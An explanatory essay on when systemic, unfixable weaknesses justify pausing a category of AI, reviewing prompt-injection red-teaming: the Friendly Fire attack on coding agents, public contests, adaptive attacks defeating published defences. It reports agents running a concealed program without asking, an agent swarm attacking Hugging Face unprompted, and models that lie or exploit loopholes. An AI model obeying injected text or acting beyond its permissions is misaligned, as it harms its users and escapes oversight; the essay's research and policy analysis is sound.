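# When Evidence of Systemic, Unfixable Danger Justifies Pausing a Category of AI

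## The question and the terms it uses

A pause on a category of AI is a temporary halt to developing, training, releasing or using a whole class of AI systems until a stated condition is met. One argument for such a pause is that the design of these systems gives them all the same dangerous weakness and nobody can repair it, so withdrawing one product or waiting for the next update would not help. Researchers and legislators now make versions of this argument about different systems, from assistants that read email to the largest models still in training. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what counts as a shared weakness, what would show that repair is impossible, how much harm is at stake, and how strong the evidence must be to justify a halt.

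### Models, agents and attacks

A language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its internal numbers, usually billions of them, until it is good at predicting the next token in a passage. A token is a word or part of one. To answer a question, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Its whole input is a single stretch of text, the prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any document the software has fetched. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C stresses that the model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data within the prompt.

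An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools as well as producing text. Ordinary software reads the model's output. When the output is a request to run code, open a page or send a message, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and lets the model continue, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A mistake that would only have produced a bad sentence in a chat window can therefore lead an agent to send an email or delete a file. A flaw or a remedy can be at the model level or the system level. The model level is the trained model alone, and the system level is the model together with its permissions, its filters, its isolation from other machines and the people who check its work.

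Suppose a woman asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One is a bakery's newsletter, and its last line asks any AI reading it to put the bakery first. She may never see that line, but the model receives it in the same prompt as her request. If the summary opens with the bakery, the line has worked as a prompt injection, which is text placed in the data an AI system reads that makes the system follow the text's author instead of its user. The newsletter is untrusted data, meaning anything that someone other than the user or operator could have written, which covers most email and nearly all of the web. Researchers often call this form "indirect" prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces it to applications that combine developers' instructions with third-party text without a reliable way to keep the two separate.

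The bakery example is minor, but the same mechanism becomes more serious as the assistant gains tools. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal demonstration in which an agent, asked to write an out-of-office reply, followed instructions in a planted message and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI then trained the product against such attacks. *AgentSys* (2026) gives two more reasons why injection through outside content can do more harm than a hostile user typing commands. An innocent user sets off the attack just by asking the agent to fetch something, and one attacker can leave the same text on many pages for many agents to find.

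In a jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block, such as giving dangerous technical help. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of behaviour at once. Jailbreaks usually harm someone outside the conversation, whereas prompt injections usually harm the user. Evidence that a system resists one kind of attack is weak evidence that it resists the other.

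Developers defend against both partly with safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable and can block a request before it reaches the main model or an answer before it reaches the user. *Understanding prompt injections* (OpenAI, 2025) describes automated monitors that similarly detect and block injection attempts, and that OpenAI can update quickly when it discovers a new attack. Because a classifier works at the system level, it can reduce the harm from a vulnerable model but doesn't make the model itself less vulnerable. Classifiers also let some attacks through and refuse some harmless work.

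### What a halt can stop, and for how long

People use "pause" loosely, so much of the disagreement about AI pauses is between people discussing different measures. A ban is a halt with no planned end. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that US Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar announced in September 2026, proposes both a ban and a pause. It would prohibit superintelligence outright, defined partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also halt the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules and review procedures.

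That "until" clause is an exit condition, meaning what someone must show or do before a pause is lifted. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a condition about knowledge: a global moratorium would be lifted when humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe. The bill's condition is mainly about institutions, so a regulator could begin work and publish its rules while the weakness that prompted the halt remained. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that conditions that track the true level of risk tend to be hard to verify. A calendar date is easy to verify but tracks the risk poorly, and developers who expect the halt to expire can spend the interval preparing to resume at greater speed.

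A recall withdraws systems that people already have. Companies' published safety policies treat recalls separately from pauses in development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Meta with a detailed process for pausing development but finds nothing on "de-deployment", which it attributes to Meta releasing its models openly. Once outsiders hold copies of a model, its developer has no dependable way to get them back. A pause that comes after an open release may therefore not reduce the existing danger.

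A restriction on use leaves the product on the market but prohibits using it in some settings or giving it some powers. For example, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, advises organisations to keep agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

A slowdown lets work continue at a lower rate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants developers to take longer to make each model safe, and specifies that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In practice, the line between a slowdown and a pause is blurry. When Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, UA.News called the delay a pause in its headline, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), though smaller-scale research continued and Amodei rejects pausing AI development.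 Limits on computing power cause the same confusion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes to block training runs above an agreed size and calls the mechanism a "Pause Button", whereas Finke points out that a ceiling on computing power would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models beneath it. Both descriptions are accurate, because such a ceiling pauses one category, the very large training runs, and slows the field as a whole.

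Besides its length, a halt has a target among four activities:

- research, which looks for new methods, often through small experiments;
- training, which produces a new model and takes most of the money and time in its first stage, pretraining;
- release, which puts the model into the hands of customers or the public;
- use, which includes use inside the developer's own offices before any release.

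A halt has to cover the activity in which the harm arises. An email assistant does harm when it reads a hostile message, so a moratorium on training new models would not address the danger from assistants already in use. If a model does harm inside the laboratory, a halt on release comes too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and argues for stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Developers have chosen narrower halts. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, for example, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work.

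### Two categories, two kinds of evidence

A category is the set of systems a pause would cover, which can be defined by design, capability, use or access. The two running examples here are agents that read untrusted data and can act on it, and frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

Most of the evidence about agents comes from attacks that researchers have carried out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gathers tests in which attacks succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time across leading models, and between 50 and 80 per cent of the time against coding agents already on the market. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest, participants sent emails to a simulated email assistant to try to make it do something its user had not requested. Anyone who doubts results like these can repeat the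 tests. But success rates in tests are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet an attacker or what they lose when they do. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection in significant numbers, though it expected them to put time and money into it. The figures also become outdated as developers retrain their models against the attacks that testers find.

The case for halting frontier models combines early incidents with forecasts, because the worst outcomes have not happened yet. Amodei cites an episode in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars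 in damage. This larger catastrophe is an extrapolation from the incident, and how convincing it is depends on how fast capabilities grow and whether safeguards improve in the meantime. Advocates of a frontier pause accept forecasts as evidence because a demonstration of the catastrophe itself would come too late to be useful. Their critics can reply that regulators can't check a forecast by rerunning it, as they could with a test.

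The categories overlap, since developers build agents on frontier models, but the weaknesses differ. An email assistant hijacked by prompt injection follows the wrong person's instructions. The agents in the Hugging Face episode pursued something no one had told them to pursue, and a complete fix for prompt injection would not have stopped them. Showing that prompt injection cannot be fixed would therefore not show that the agents' flaw cannot be fixed.

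### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for pausing a category because of built-in danger needs five premises:

1. The systems in the category share a weakness.
2. The weakness cannot be fixed.
3. The weakness creates a serious danger.
4. A pause would reduce that danger by more than it costs.
5. No lesser measure would do nearly as well.

A case for a pause can easily establish danger without establishing that a pause is justified. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reconstructs the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a safety case, the structured argument that engineers use to justify running a hazardous plant. In the reconstruction, the book's central claim is "building it causes catastrophe". According to the paper, the decision to shut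 down frontier development requires a broader claim, that a country should decommission its whole system for developing such AI, now and by treaty. Someone can accept that the danger is real and still reject the treaty or the timing.

Each of the five premises can be false even if the other four are true. The first is false if only one company's product has the weakness, in which case the remedy is to repair or recall that product. A weakness is a property that can lead to harm, whether or not it has done so. It is systemic when members of the category share it because of a common cause in their design. Ten products that fail the same test might share a cause, or they might have ten separate bugs. European Union law uses "systemic risk" differently, to refer to the scale of the possible harm.

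The second premise is easy to overstate. "Unfixable" has meaning only for a given level, a given span of time and a given set of acceptable trade-offs. The AI Now Institute, for instance, holds that developers cannot remedy the flaw in agents at the model level, which leaves open how much the surrounding system could contain it. If nobody could ever repair or contain the weakness, a pause would have no end point, and its supporters would be asking for a ban. The argument for a pause therefore requires a weakness that nobody can fix now with acceptable trade-offs, and some prospect that research, a different design or better containment will change that.

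The bakery newsletter shows how the third premise can fail. The assistant has a real and perhaps permanent weakness, but the result is only a slightly odd summary. The risks that matter are residual risk, which remains after all safeguards are applied, and marginal risk, which a system adds beyond what people could already do without it.

The fourth premise depends on consequences outside the technology. A halt gives up benefits, and it may not reduce the danger if developers elsewhere continue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The answer may also depend on how long the halt lasts, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asks leaders to weigh risks and benefits separately for pauses of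 different lengths. The fifth premise fails if, for example, preventing an agent from sending messages while it reads strangers' email would remove most of the danger and keep most of the usefulness.

All five premises raise the question of how sure one must be. Suppose a legislator gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent and treats them as independent. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The premises are in fact linked, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a conclusion that depends on several claims can be improbable even if each claim is plausible. The legislator may still have reason to vote for a pause. People insure their houses against fires that will very probably never happen, and a one-in-three chance of preventing a catastrophe might justify a costly halt, though the same chance of preventing a nuisance would not.

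The answer also depends on the burden and standard of proof. The burden of proof determines whether the government must make the case for stopping a system or the developer must make the case for running it. The standard of proof determines how strong that case must be, and it need not be the same for every halt. Evidence too weak to justify a permanent ban on training could be enough to justify delaying one release by a month.

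## Which systems share the weakness

A failed security test does not show whether a weakness is systemic. If a programming mistake in one product caused it, repairing that product removes it. But when the weakness comes from a design that many products share, repairing one does nothing for the others, and new products built the same way will have the weakness from the start.

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that Anthropic issued three patches in six months for attacks that reached Claude Code, its agent for programmers, through configuration files. These files are of a few known types, so ordinary software can identify them and ask the user's permission before the agent relies on them. It is much harder to write such a rule for every sentence in every file an agent might read. If attackers can use ordinary text instead, the fault may lie in the design rather than in one product's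 handling of one kind of file.

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to describe the scale of harm, whatever its cause, and applies the term only to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). One company's model could therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act because of a fault found in no other model. A flaw common to every small email assistant on the market could be a systemic weakness even if those assistants fall far below the Act's threshold.

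### The Friendly Fire study

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now published the *Exploit Brief* in July 2026 and named their attack "Friendly Fire". They asked two widely used coding agents to check someone else's software library for security problems, a job both developers advertise their products for. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran in a mode where a classifier approves the commands it rates as safe and refers only the doubtful ones to a person.

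The researchers added misleading text and a concealed program to the library. During the review, the agents ran the program without asking the user, which would let an attacker execute commands on the user's machine. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 reported that something about the added files did not match, then ran the program anyway.

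The study has limits. AI Now Institute reports that the attack succeeded "numerous times" but gives no success rate, and warns that results may vary between runs and after updates. The researchers stopped once their program had run, and did not try to break out of an isolated environment or move on to other machines. Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Friendly Fire Exploit* that Codex's default settings block the attack. If so, the result for Codex depended partly on a permission setting and is weaker evidence about GPT-5.5 itself. Anthropic and OpenAI had not responded to a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*.

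AI Now's recommendations concern deployment. The institute advises organisations to keep agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure, and urges governments to reconsider policies that push agents into defensive work. It also discourages some cautious set-ups in which a person approves each action, because people under time pressure stop reading what they approve. Anthropic and OpenAI could follow all of this advice and still train new models and sell these two agents for other work, so AI Now is asking for much less than a pause on development.

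### From four models to any agent

AI Now Institute draws a conclusion much wider than its test: "If you use an agent, there is likely a way to compromise that use." Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, made a similar inference when he told ITPro that an attack that works unchanged across two vendors reveals a structural property of agents, not a software bug. His company sells security products, but his reasoning is sound, since separate engineering teams are unlikely to make an identical mistake by chance. However, the shared failure doesn't show which structural property is responsible. Claude Code and Codex both use language models, and both let a classifier approve commands. The attack had to get past the model and the classifier, so the shared failure could reflect a weakness in either.

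Three kinds of evidence would support the claim that untested systems share the weakness: failures across many vendors' systems, attacks that carry over from one model to another, and a known cause that is also present in the untested systems.

Two public contests provide evidence about which systems share the weakness. Gray Swan AI, a company that runs competitions in attacking AI systems, held one of them in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from eight developers, in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules, and every model failed on every kind of behaviour tested. Attacks hidden in outside data (prompt injections) succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed into the chat (jailbreaks).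 The total includes both types, so it is not a count of hijacked agents.

The second contest tested only injection through outside data and gave attackers a harder task: they had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine developers, and 8,648 succeeded. The overall success rate was about 3.2 per cent, and rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took part in the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that every model was successfully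 attacked at least once and that the models "differed sharply".

A model that faces thousands of attacks can easily fail at least once. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They also had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack, including a view of the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. But an agent that reads thousands of messages a day gives attackers many chances, even if only half a per cent of attacks work.

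The transfer results are better evidence about cause than the totals are. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Plausibly, the weaker models have their own faults as well as a shared one, and only attacks on the shared fault get through the best defences. But 44 attacks is a small sample, and contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may exaggerate the transfer.

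*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also finds that attacks optimised on open models, using access to their internal workings, did not transfer to frontier models. Results from small open models alone are therefore poor evidence about the agents most people use. Friendly Fire avoids this problem by testing current commercial products.

However many models fail, tests alone cannot show that every AI agent has the weakness, because the next model might be different. A known cause would justify extending the conclusion to every system that has that cause. The cause usually proposed is that models receive instructions and data in a single prompt. If that is right, untested agents built on such models also have the weakness. An agent whose model receives instructions through a separate channel would need its own tests before anyone could conclude the same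 about it.

The weakness has a shared cause, but its severity varies between systems. In the 2026 contest, the developer and its training methods predicted resistance better than general capability did. The gap between products has since become wide. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes results that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0, 30.4 and 43.9 per cent against the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

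Such rankings depend heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, which put the three versions in the opposite order. Attacks through outside content succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 against Terra and 2.94 against Luna. Even for a single model, rates can vary widely by use. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's rates for Opus 4.8 differ about tenfold between uses. In coding, 7.03 per cent of single attempts succeeded without added safeguards and 2.09 per cent with them.

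The best counter-example to "any agent" comes from the same launch. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested in its own software. Those scenarios were not a random sample of what a browser agent meets, and real attackers will look for whatever the testers left out. Even in a random sample of 129, finding no successful attacks would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

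A Google DeepMind study shows how much a model's apparent security can depend on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that attacks collected from human contestants now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then used AI models as the attackers, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The strongest defender, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attack in 66 scenarios. Three earlier Gemini models did so in between 1 and 10, and three leading open-weight models in 1 each. When weaker Gemini models were the attackers, with 150 attempts, Argon resisted every attack.

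Kurakin and colleagues at Google tested no model from Anthropic or OpenAI, and they switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. They counted any unrequested action as a successful attack, even a harmless one, so a model that obeys a stranger's trivial request but would refuse a dangerous one still fails. Their experiment measures the shared weakness itself, which is that a model follows the wrong person. It supports the claim that agents built on current language models remain susceptible, including those that looked nearly immune a few months earlier. It provides much less support for the claim that a stranger could make any such agent do serious damage, because that depends on the agent's powers and defences.

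### One model, many deployments

When many products run on the same model, one attack can defeat them together. Mallah (2026) calls this correlated failure in *NIST RFI Response*, a Future of Life Institute submission to the US standards agency. He argues that the risk across a large deployment may be orders of magnitude greater than the risk from one agent.

Suppose 10,000 businesses each run an email agent, and a malicious message has a 1 per cent chance of hijacking each agent. If the agents fail independently, about 100 will be hijacked, and almost always between 70 and 130. If they all use one model and the message works on either all or none of them, the average is still 100, but there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing happens and a 1 per cent chance that all 10,000 businesses lose control of their agents at once.

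Real deployments fall between these extremes. If *n* agents each fail with probability *p*, and the failures of any two have correlation *ρ*, the variance in the number of failures is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. In the example, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from about 10 failures to about 315. Correlation makes it more likely that very many agents will fail at once, although the expected number of failures stays the same. Simultaneous failures do extra harm when the victims rely on each other or on the same few specialists for help.

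There is little evidence so far on how correlated agents' weaknesses are. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested an attack tuned on one coding agent against agents built on the same model with other software frameworks. The attack succeeded about 72 per cent of the time on one measure and 63 per cent on another, although vulnerability varied considerably between frameworks. Chance also reduces the correlation. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, some failed.

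Changing supplier gives only partial protection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* finds that models from the same developer tend to fail in similar ways. Because so many attacks transferred between models, it also warns of correlated failures across different systems. With the later contest's results, this suggests that an organisation using the most resistant model gains little by adding a weaker one as a safeguard, because an attack that beats the first will often beat the second.

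A shared model is also easier to repair. When its developer hosts it, one update reaches every business that uses it, and suspending it can protect them all. Correlated failure is therefore a strong reason to be able to halt one popular model quickly. It supports halting a whole category only to the extent that attacks that work on one developer's models also work on others'.

### Where to draw the line

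More systems usually share the cause of a weakness than anyone wants to pause, since many of them, such as the email assistant that only writes summaries, can do little harm. Proposals therefore add a test of design, capability, training compute or use to pick out the dangerous ones. Each test misclassifies some systems, as shown here for a regulator who wants to stop strangers from hijacking agents and doing serious damage.

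| Line drawn by | Example | Wrongly includes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Agents whose model reads untrusted data | An agent that can only show its user a summary | A differently built agent that strangers can hijack by another route |
| Capability | Agents able to find and exploit software flaws | A skilled agent that reads only its owner's code | An unskilled agent that can make payments |
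| Training compute | Models trained with more than a set number of operations | A very large model without tools | A small model in charge of a company's mailbox |
| Use | Agents in critical infrastructure | A power company's agent that reads only the company's manuals | The same hijackable agent at an accountancy firm |

AI Now combines several of these lines. Its detailed recommendation covers any agent that takes in untrusted data and also meets at least one of four conditions:

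- it can execute arbitrary code;
- it has access to security-critical environments, which AI Now Institute says include the host machine, configuration files and remote services;
- its output goes into an automated pipeline that does not clean the data it receives;
- its output informs decisions about security or safety.

This is better than a line based on design alone because it accounts for what a hijacked agent could do. But the second condition is hard to apply. If every remote service counts, the category includes almost every useful agent, since an assistant that sends email uses one. If only especially sensitive services count, someone has to list them.

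The first condition is clearer but would be a poor test by itself. In the 2026 contest, attacks succeeded in 4.82 per cent of attempts against agents that used ordinary business tools, compared with 2.51 per cent against coding agents. In one scenario, an attacker could make the user miss a contract deadline, without running any code, by having the agent mark an email about it as read.

Eljan Mahammadli of the security company Polygraf AI would draw the category more narrowly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he agrees that the weakness is architectural and that a model update will not remove it, but he rejects the conclusion that AI is unfit for defensive work. In his view, the danger arises when a single process handles untrusted data, can run commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier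 as a guard.

AI Now's list includes agents that can execute arbitrary code or have sensitive access, while Mahammadli's requires both. An agent that examines strangers' code on a disposable machine with no network connection and no passwords is therefore only on AI Now's list. AI Now replies that isolation software has flaws too, and cites two recently disclosed in Claude Code's. Those flaws are a reason to doubt a particular barrier, but Friendly Fire did not cross one, so the study can't be used to choose between the two categories.

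*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) ranks systems by how much control people hand over, from programs in which the model's output has no effect on what the software does next to agents that write and run new code. It argues that risk rises with each level and that developers should not build the highest. The paper is concerned with more than prompt injection, and its highest level is a poor guide to which systems are vulnerable to that attack. That level leaves out an email assistant with a fixed set of tools, which a stranger can hijack, and includes an agent that writes and tests mathematical programs on a sealed computer.

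The boundary of the top level is also unclear. Claude Code in its automatic mode writes and runs code, but a classifier screens the commands. If this screening means the agent is not "fully" autonomous, a developer can take a system out of the category by adding the kind of safeguard that Friendly Fire defeated. Mallah suggests sorting agents by a combination of their autonomy, their authority, the harm they could cause and the setting in which they work. That would separate a read-only research assistant from an agent that can make payments, but it would require a judgement about each system.

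A limit on training compute leaves much less to judgement. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's figure. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The treaty uses compute largely because inspectors can check it. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can find and monitor.

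The draft sets a low compute limit because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model. The limit would have covered DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Better algorithms and data would keep improving models below the limit, so the draft also restricts some research and allows the parties to change the thresholds.

The treaty's case for a common cause differs from AI Now's. The treaty argues that developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and that no one can adjust a trained model's internal numbers to give it a chosen goal. It cites models that lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. Small models come from the same kind of training, so if the argument is right, they share the cause, and the compute threshold is a rough estimate of where it becomes dangerous. That estimate could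 be wrong even if the argument about training is correct.

The compute threshold is a poor fit for hijacked agents. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so it would be monitored but not prohibited. A developer could then connect it to a mailbox without another large training run. The draft also preserves access to existing AI applications, so the agents in the Friendly Fire study could stay in use after the treaty came into force.

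## What it takes to show that a weakness cannot be fixed

A weakness shared by many systems can still be fixed if it has a common cause that someone can remove. Thousands of websites used to have a database flaw called SQL injection, and programmers got rid of most of it by changing how they wrote database commands. Advocates of a pause have to show that the weakness that lets attackers hijack AI agents is harder to fix than SQL injection was. This is difficult to judge because people use "unfixable" for at least five different claims.

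### Five claims behind one word

The email assistant that reads the bakery's newsletter can illustrate them all:

1. Nobody has patched the weakness yet. The vendor knows a repair, or could easily find one, and users are waiting for it, as users of Claude Code were before Anthropic patched the attacks through configuration files.
2. Nobody knows a repair. Researchers have looked for a way to stop the assistant from obeying newsletters and have not found one that works reliably.
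3. Nobody can repair the model, but engineers can contain the weakness around it. The model still obeys the newsletter, but the software gives it no means of sending or deleting anything.
4. The only repair removes the useful function. An assistant that reads nothing written by strangers is safe from them, but it can't summarise the morning's email.
5. Repair is provably impossible. Someone has derived from stated assumptions that no repair can work, however long people keep trying.

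An unpatched flaw is a reason to suspend one product for a few days or weeks. Pausing a category makes more sense if nobody knows how to repair the flaw, because research could find a repair and end the pause. If containment works, a regulator can require it. If a repair would remove the useful function, people have to decide whether that function is worth the risk, and they may decide differently for newsletters than for bank payments. Proof that no repair is possible would support a ban or permanent restriction instead of a pause.

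Specialists who write about prompt injection mostly say that nobody knows how to fix it completely. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, takes that view of agents and advises designers to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage. He accepts this technical premise but not the conclusion that advocates of a pause draw from it, because he considers AI far too powerful to abandon. David C goes a little further and sees a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

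OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. People still use email without expecting scams to disappear. OpenAI's stated goal is an agent that users can trust as they would a competent, security-conscious colleague. Even such a colleague occasionally falls for a trick, so a developer could meet that goal without removing the weakness.

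### One channel for instructions and data

David C bases his pessimism on an argument about design, which is easiest to follow by comparison with SQL injection. Suppose a website asks for a visitor's surname and pastes the answer into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of a command instead can change what the database does. A parameterised query prevents this. The program specifies the command with a gap for the surname, and the database fixes the command's structure before filling the gap. The database doesn't have to recognise an attack, because nothing in the gap can act as a command.

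A language model has no such gap, because the user's request and the newsletter arrive in the same prompt. Developers can put markers around the newsletter and train the model to give marked text less authority. This makes the model less likely to obey instructions in the newsletter, but it does not rule out obedience the way a parameterised query does.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, find the same confusion of data with commands in two old flaws, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data spills into memory that controls a program. In cross-site scripting, a visitor's text runs as code on a web page. They argue that engineers made progress on both through structural changes, and that better detection of attacks did not solve either problem. They also cite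 measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not reliably separate instructions from data, even with prompting or further training.

This is a good argument that training cannot provide a guarantee. Narisetty and colleagues claim only this, since some defences do keep the success rate of ordinary attacks low. A model without a guarantee can still fail very rarely. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 per cent of automated attacks delivered directly through the chat, far below its rate for attacks through outside content, although the model reads a single stream of text in both cases.

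Resistance has also improved while the single channel has stayed the same. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, with 150 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3 scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 31, 3.8 Flash in 34 and Argon itself in 87. But attackers improve too. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73 scenarios when the attacker was also 3.8 Flash, compared with 34 against Argon. A developer who tests only against current attackers may therefore learn little about how well a model will resist future ones.

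The argument might not apply to a future model that labels every token with its origin in a form that no text could imitate. David C's reasoning doesn't rule this out, although he doubts that current methods, which add a distinction to a technology that lacks one, can achieve it.

Even a perfect label might not be enough. A database never needs to treat a surname as a command, but people often want an agent to act on what strangers write, such as a customer's request or the installation notes for a piece of software. The agent would have to judge which of their instructions its user would endorse, and an attacker could still influence that judgement.

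An attacker also may not need to give an instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. For example, a false notice that a supplier has changed its bank account contains only data. Accountants can tell their employer from a stranger and still pay fake invoices. Separate channels for instructions and data would stop text disguised as the user's command, but would do much less against a plausible lie.

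The single channel is therefore strong evidence that nobody can repair the model itself now, but weaker evidence that nobody ever will. Rescorla gives a broader reason to doubt a fix. Ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote, but nobody can reliably predict how a trained model will respond to a new input, even one very similar to its training examples. If he is right, even a model with two channels would remain somewhat unreliable.

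### The record of failed defences

Researchers have tried many repairs, but for years they mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks. Such tests can't show how a defence holds up against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes approach to suit it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers.

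None of the 12 defences withstood the new attacks, which succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Most of the defences' creators had reported almost no successful attacks. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, failed 2 per cent of the time on a standard test and 96 per cent of the time against the new attacks. PIGuard, a filter for detecting malicious text, did better than most but still failed 71 per cent of the time. Two of the 12 defences mainly address jailbreaks, so ten bear directly on hijacked agents.

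Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, feedback that an outsider would not normally get, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. A filter that a determined expert can beat may still stop careless attackers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend filters for that limited purpose. Their results rule out these defences as complete repairs, but not as ways of reducing harm.

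Several later reports of failure concern defences that had already failed, so a count of failed defences should include each one only once. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds that PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and MELON, all among the original 12, again look strong on fixed tests, while adaptive attacks against such defences succeed up to 50 per cent of the time. Meta's SecAlign-70B was also one of the 13 models that attackers beat in the public contest Dziemian and colleagues describe.

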